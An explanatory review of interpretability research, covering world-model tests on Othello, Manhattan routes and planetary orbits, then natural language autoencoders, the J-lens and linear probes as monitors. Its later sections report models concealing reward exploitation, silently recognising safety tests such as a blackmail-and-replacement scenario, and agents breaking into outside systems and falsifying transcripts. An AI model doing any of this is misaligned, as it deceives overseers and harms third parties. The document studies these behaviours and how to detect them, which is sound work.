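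Testing longer continuations reveals a model's failure to distinguish states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two distinct states of a minimal automaton have at least one continuation that is valid from only one of them. The shortest such continuation may be many tokens long. In another Connect 4 example, the shortest continuation that distinguishes two positions has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are valid from both.

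Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this theorem. The compression test checks that the network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. The distinction test checks that the network accepts different continuations after sequences that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the true differences between continuations that the network reproduces.

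### Taxi routes in Manhattan

To apply the tests, Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and the compass directions for getting there. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, like those traffic might cause, and the third from 91 million random walks. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

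The researchers also fitted a linear probe to predict the current intersection from the last layer. In the detour columns, each turn the network chose had the stated probability of being replaced by a random legal turn. The destination could always still be reached.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
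|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of routes would have no detours. The network completed 69% of routes, which suggests that it usually failed after a single detour. But its training data contained no routes with detours, so the failures could come from the unfamiliar kind of sequence as well as from an inaccurate map.

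A probe could identify the random-walk network's location 99% of the time, and the network coped with most detours, but for half of the states tested it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. The compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one sequence, and the network failed if any token in them had too low a probability after the other sequence. If continuations failed independently, a failure rate of only 2.3% per continuation would produce a score of 0.50. The low score shows that inconsistencies were widespread but gives little indication of how serious each one was.

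They also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and used a real street wherever a route allowed it. When a network took a turn that did not exist, the algorithm added the street that best fit the turns that followed. The map for the random-walk network, built from 6,400 routes, had streets labelled northwest that left the intersection facing east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets between their ends. As a control, they added random errors to routes from the true map, at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone cannot explain the network's strange streets. This method assumes that the network has one fixed map, which may be false.

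The Othello network trained on random games passed the tests, scoring 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, and it continued to play correctly after detours. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. All the language models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier.

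### Planets and the law of gravity

How a network learns something new could also reveal its world model. A learner given a few examples has to guess a general rule, and its inductive bias is the set of rules it tends to guess. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a network with a given world model should prefer rules that depend only on that model's states. They train the network further on many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state, then check whether its answers to new inputs also depend only on the state.

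Their main example is planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, which predicted its position accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, with each coordinate represented by one of 7,000 tokens. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

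The researchers then gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the predicted strength of the force. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance between the bodies. When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, it predicted the forces well and the search recovered Newton's law.

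The strange formulas do not show that the network follows five peculiar laws, because a search for formulas will return something odd for any set of bad predictions. The evidence comes from the poor predictions themselves and from a more general test using 100 small data sets. In that test, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

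In a small additional experiment, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received five orbits with ten values of the force on each, without being told what the values represented. They mostly failed to fill in the remaining values. These models date from 2025, and the experiment was too small to show much about language models in general.

The Othello results from the same paper are mixed. The researchers assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board position, trained networks on a few labelled openings, and compared the networks' outputs for openings that led to the same position and to different ones. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. A transformer trained from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining did not help. Pretraining helped a great deal on more natural questions about the board.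 The pretrained transformer predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one trained from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks track a coarser state. They trained a network to output the whole board and found that when it got the board wrong, the predicted board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, as if the network had recovered "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what a world model is for. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the realist view, which judges a world model by how faithfully it matches reality, with the pragmatist view, which judges it by its usefulness for the system's goals. Confusing two boards that allow the same moves does no harm if the network only ever has to find legal moves, but it matters when a new task depends on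 the difference between them.

### A reply about ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on planets partly to how the network's input was encoded. Each of the 7,000 tokens for a coordinate began training with its own random vector, so the network started with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. After training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit ended up in four blurred clouds. When positions are represented this poorly, the network cannot compute r accurately, let alone 1/r².

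In smaller experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found that halving the number of tokens cut the probe's unexplained variance by about 60%, while doubling the training data cut it by about 55%. For planets, they replaced the tokens with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until a predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors, and it predicted orbits better than any version with tokens.

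Newton's force still did not appear when the network was given the last 100 positions. Linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They conclude that a network given many past positions fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did, whereas one given only the last two has to calculate the planet's acceleration.

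This changes what the original failure means, because a network that represents an orbit's ellipse does have a model of planetary motion, though not the one Vafa and colleagues tested for. The ellipse also gave more accurate long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone does not favour Newton's force law. Liu and colleagues still agree with Vafa and colleagues that accurate prediction is not enough for a world model. They speculate that a network that has learned the force law would generalise better to situations unlike its training data.

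Their own evidence comes from a probe. All their orbits had the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and a probe might recover such a quantity from a wide layer even if the network doesn't use it. The same kind of probe recovers the force much better from one version of the network than from the other, and this contrast is more persuasive than either score alone. A high score still does not establish that the network could apply the force to a new task, as the 2025 test required.

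### Lookup tables and maps that break

Li and colleagues do not infer a world model from behaviour alone, however good it is. A program could predict every board in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a long table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument in 1981 about an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each reply.

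A program that looked up the legal moves in a table of every possible sequence would pass both of the 2024 tests, even with detours, because every legal sequence would have an entry. It would do badly on the 2025 test, because two sequences that led to the same board would have separate entries, and teaching the program something new about one would not change the other. Testing how a system learns therefore answers the lookup-table objection better than testing how it performs.

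The objection is also weaker for larger worlds. There are about a trillion possible routes of 40 turns with two choices at each turn, far more than a network with 1.5 billion parameters could store. A network that handles new random walks through Manhattan must therefore be summarising the route so far in some way, though its behaviour alone does not show whether that summary resembles a map.

Vafa and colleagues worry instead that a probe can overstate what a network has learned. Their location probe alone would suggest that the network trained on shortest routes usually represented its current position, yet closing a single street was enough to make the network fail. A state that researchers can decode, but that the network cannot use after a small change of route, is little help in navigation.

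The two sides of this dispute are partly discussing different things. The probe tested for the current intersection, while a map also has to record which streets connect it to others. Li and colleagues deliberately left such transitions out of their definition, so a network could satisfy it for locations and still have no usable map. The 2025 paper also points out that several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe cannot determine which of them the network relies on. Interventions can help determine this if researchers have thought of the right candidate descriptions.

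Behavioural tests do not show why a network failed. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, explain that linguists who distinguish performance from competence often blame a speaker's mistakes on limits of memory or attention and still credit the speaker with knowing the grammar. A network can likewise perform well without being competent, or perform poorly despite being competent. They also warn that excusing failures in this way requires independent evidence. When the taxi network failed after a detour, it might have stopped representing its location correctly, or it might have represented its location correctly and failed to plan from there. Combining the behavioural test with a location probe applied at that moment would help to distinguish the two.

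### What makes a state a representation

Philosophers have asked what an internal state needs, beyond a correlation with something, to represent it. Millière and Buckner compare a successful probe to someone who throws wooden letters into a pond and works out the word from the ripples. The pond does not represent the word, even though its ripples carry the information. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they say that the state must carry information about the feature and influence the system's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and that the system must be able to get the feature wrong.

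A probe addresses only the first requirement. For the second, Millière and Buckner describe an experiment on how BERT matches a verb to its subject when a relative clause comes between them. Researchers found directions that encoded whether a word was inside such a clause, then moved the verb's activation to the wrong side of the boundary. Linguistic theory predicts more agreement errors if the activation wrongly places the verb inside the clause, and fewer if it places the verb outside. An effect in the predicted direction is better evidence than a general fall in accuracy, which any disturbance might cause.

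Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why correlation is weak evidence that an internal variable represents something. Any network that predicts data from a complicated process has to compress that data, and efficient compression produces variables that correlate with the process whether or not they represent anything. Drawing on other philosophers, they add that the variable must help cause the relevant behaviour, and that the network must exploit it in a way that explains the network's success. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at Anthropic fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is clear evidence that the feature can influence behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model uses it at ordinary strengths.

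The requirement that a state can be wrong is the hardest to apply, because something has to determine what the state is supposed to represent. One answer, which Beckmann and Queloz take from Mollo and Millière (2025), is that training gives internal states functions by selecting them for their effects, much as evolution gives the heart the function of pumping blood. On this view, a state whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge is wrong when it activates for something else.

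The Othello results show a difficulty with this answer. Training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves, so its states could have the function of representing the whole board or only as much of the board as determines those moves. If the network confuses two boards with identical legal moves, it has made an error only on the first reading.

Errors could also provide a test for the coordinates of places. Suppose a probe puts a small town in the wrong country. The probe is only an approximate fit, so the mistake might come from the probe. It more plausibly comes from the model if the model also gives the wrong country when asked about the town, and moving the activation to the town's true location corrects the answer. Accurate probe results cannot provide this evidence, because the model's position for the town is then the same as the true one.

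Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding: having concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unifies those facts. The last two can be far apart, as Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law suggest. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models reach all three levels in some cases but also rely on memorised fragments and shallow rules, sometimes for the same task. Li and colleagues similarly think that when a network satisfies their definition only approximately, this is evidence that a world model explains part of its behaviour, and that rules of thumb may explain the rest.

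Some critics doubt that even a perfect world model would amount to understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) discusses an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer built from falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. Someone who tracked every domino could predict which ones would fall without learning that a particular domino stayed standing because the number was prime.

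## Reading the activations of deployed models

Companies that run large language models have a practical reason to read activations. When a model misbehaves in a test, its developers want to know why, and whether it recognised the test without saying so. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that turn activations into words and applied both to the company's Claude models. The results for Claude are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot repeat them without access to Claude's activations.

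### From an activation to text and back

A linear probe finds only properties that someone has labelled, and a sparse autoencoder produces features that someone still has to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in ordinary text, without labels for what the activations contain.

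A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts as two copies of the model under study, which become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation, and the activation itself replaces the vector of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer outputs a few short snippets of text. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the snippets but not the original text, and a linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

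Both copies train on the same error. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor directly. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a description is higher the closer the reconstructor's estimate is to h.

Training from plain copies of the model went badly because the verbalizer had never received a late-layer activation as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on examples. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. After this stage, the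 pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

The reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether the text is true, or even readable. In some early runs without the imitation stage, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To check whether the final versions relied on a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

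They also ran five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, which suggests that it had already learned most of this ability from imitation. A language model that could read the full text would do well on all five tests, so the results show that training improves the descriptions, but not that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

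### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while examining Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" seems not to have caused the switch, because the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Across five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

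Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples. This is the best evidence in the audit that the descriptions are useful, because the descriptions led to a correct prediction about something outside the activations.

In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, features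 for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed a feature for the tool's answer. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them and using the edits to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote this description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two estimates. When the steering vector was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common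 endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were incoherent. Replacing the activation with the estimate from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer already known to encode the planned rhyme.

In a similar experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers but did not name the desired output, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering along the difference produced more odd numbers than steering along a random direction. The behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

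### Unspoken recognition of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him in a transcript that never mentioned a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

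To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. Another language model flagged the whole transcript if it judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand, and this second model agreed with them on 97%.

The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model's own text never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, it flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough level of noise, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small grading errors also add up, because the method flags a transcript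 if the grader flags any one of 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, the method would flag nearly 5% of transcripts by mistake.

Stronger evidence comes from changing how much a situation resembles a test. Steering Opus 4.6 towards recognising a test raised the measure on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away lowered it. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

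The measure therefore tracks something related to recognising a test, but its size can't be interpreted on its own. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. This happened because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model did so, and descriptions of even the neighbouring tokens gave no sign that it recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

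### Ways a description can be wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions, though it concerns the same dynasty. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

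All these checks compare a description with the text the model read. Claims that the model suspects a test or has planned a rhyme cannot be checked this way, and nobody knows whether the same error rates apply to them. The proportion of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it raises the same concern as a complex probe. It might infer something plausible from an activation and describe that inference as if the activation contained it. It sees only one activation, not the whole conversation, which limits such guesses but doesn't prevent them.

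One auditing experiment used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents equipped with an NLA could discover the cause of its behaviour without access to its training data, while agents with a sparse autoencoder did not reliably do better than those without one. The study did not appear in the NLA's own training texts, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and so had the same information in its weights. This makes it hard to tell whether the verbalizer's descriptions came from the activation or from its own weights. They are good evidence that the model had learned about the study, but weaker evidence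 that a particular activation encoded it.

What an NLA reveals also depends on the layer it is trained on. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through this model mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting them, which appeared in an NLA trained just before the midpoint. An auditor who looked at only one layer could easily miss that idea. A model may also carry information that it cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to name the hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even when other methods can detect the trigger.

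### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, focuses on the limits of verbal report. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activation that the model can talk about. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read from. Gurnee and colleagues use the theory to describe how information functions in a model, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

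Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the model's final activation would change if one number in an earlier activation rose slightly. The researchers calculate this table for a layer at many positions in 1,000 texts, including the effects on later tokens, and average the results to get a single matrix J. They then apply the model's own last step, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to score every token in the vocabulary:

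scores = W · norm(Jh).

Here h is the activation being read, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging over contexts distinguishes a general tendency to say a word from an effect limited to one context. Suppose a small step along one direction raises the score for "bug" by 3 in one context out of 100 and has no effect in the others. Its average effect is 0.03, while a direction that raises the score by 1 in every context has an average effect of 1 and so contributes much more to the reading. But averaging also cancels opposite effects. In the XOR network described earlier, a step along (1, 1) raises the output in one region and lowers it equally in the next, so a lens averaged evenly over both regions would show no effect.

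The J-lens is a linear readout, like a probe, but its weights come from how the model's activations affect its output, not from a researcher's labels. It therefore starts with some evidence that what it reads influences the output, which a probe lacks. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to an early activation, which only works if all layers use the same coordinates. The J-lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers.

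When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. While it counted, the lens's top words included "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other examples, the lens's words indicated that the model had noticed an error in code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

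Each token has its own direction, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Only a small number are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that a few of these directions can build the J-space, and tested its role with several interventions:

- They swapped two concepts by measuring how far an activation lay along each one's direction, exchanging the two values and leaving everything at right angles to both directions unchanged.
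- They suppressed the J-space as a whole. The model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning.
- During safety tests, they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

The last result is a reason to distrust a model's good behaviour when it has recognised that it is being tested, although the removal may also have disturbed overlapping features.

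Gurnee and colleagues also applied the idea to training. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but they did not train its behaviour directly. Its behaviour improved in the same situations even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This supports their claim that a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for verbal report.

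The J-lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although extensions can handle some phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just give the next word. The J-space has no sharp boundary, because it depends on how many directions are allowed at once, a choice the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so the model can have a problem that the J-lens doesn't show.

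Noisy slopes from some positions also corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted activations into clusters, calculated a separate matrix for each and learned how much weight to give it. In practice, the weighting mostly discarded bad clusters. They report that the new lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

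Outside scrutiny of the workspace claim began before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of questions to Anthropic in May and June, some of which led to changes in the report. *J-Space*, an explanatory article from Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction of the lens on an open model and concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

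### Linear probes as monitors

An NLA requires too much computation to monitor a model continuously. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per activation, so it could run on every token a model processes.

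To use a probe as a monitor, an operator chooses a threshold and raises an alarm when the probe's score exceeds it. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. An AUC does not determine either rate, because it averages over all thresholds. The table shows what different AUCs would mean if the scores of harmless and harmful cases followed two bell curves of equal width.

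| AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.55 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

A probe with an AUC of 0.95, which would be excellent in most of the experiments described so far, can still raise mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe would catch 50 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. At a rate of 0.1%, it would catch 22 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Such a probe could be used to select conversations for a more expensive check.

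On unfamiliar data, a probe may stop telling harmful cases from harmless ones, as when truth probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on flattering lies. Or it may continue to rank cases correctly while all the scores shift. If a new kind of conversation raised every score by one standard deviation, the AUC would stay the same, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms would produce 9%. Operators therefore have to measure false alarms on their own traffic, and measure them again when the traffic or the model changes.

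### Complete mechanisms and present-day safety

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

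One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what a model computes. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company was assessing its own models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating such incidents often requires knowing what influenced the model at the time.

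An incident at OpenAI illustrates that need. In July 2026, agents in a test there broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning. One group, METR, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved, and its 91-page report never mentions activations. Henry argues that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read its activations. He also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. That is a reason to build tools for practical problems, but also to doubt that current tools could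 have explained the attack.

OpenAI's published approach relies more on behaviour. Its *How we measure alignment* lists fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI has turned to outsiders for some work on activations. It signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training.

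Goodfire is also now the most prominent defender of the goal that Anthropic has moved away from. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can understand a network through its own units, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. Researchers had turned to autoencoders partly because many units in the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation, but Cammarata blames faults in the network's design and weak tools. He reports that 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret when the design is improved, with no change in size or training data. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes the units of language models as sparse, predictable and easy to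 summarize.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the numbers are Goodfire's own. He estimates from preliminary checks that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function; a pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's output. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but overstated, and warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. He also reports that some people at OpenAI were very enthusiastic, while interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. A short description of a unit's function can also leave out weak activations that still matter to the network, so explaining most units separately does not yet explain the whole computation.

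Goodfire's research on curved features seeks a different kind of explanation from the one NLAs give. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs cannot currently reveal the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses. For example, an NLA might describe an activation as about Wednesday without showing that the days lie on a circle. That description may be enough to investigate a single conversation, but not to steer smoothly between days.
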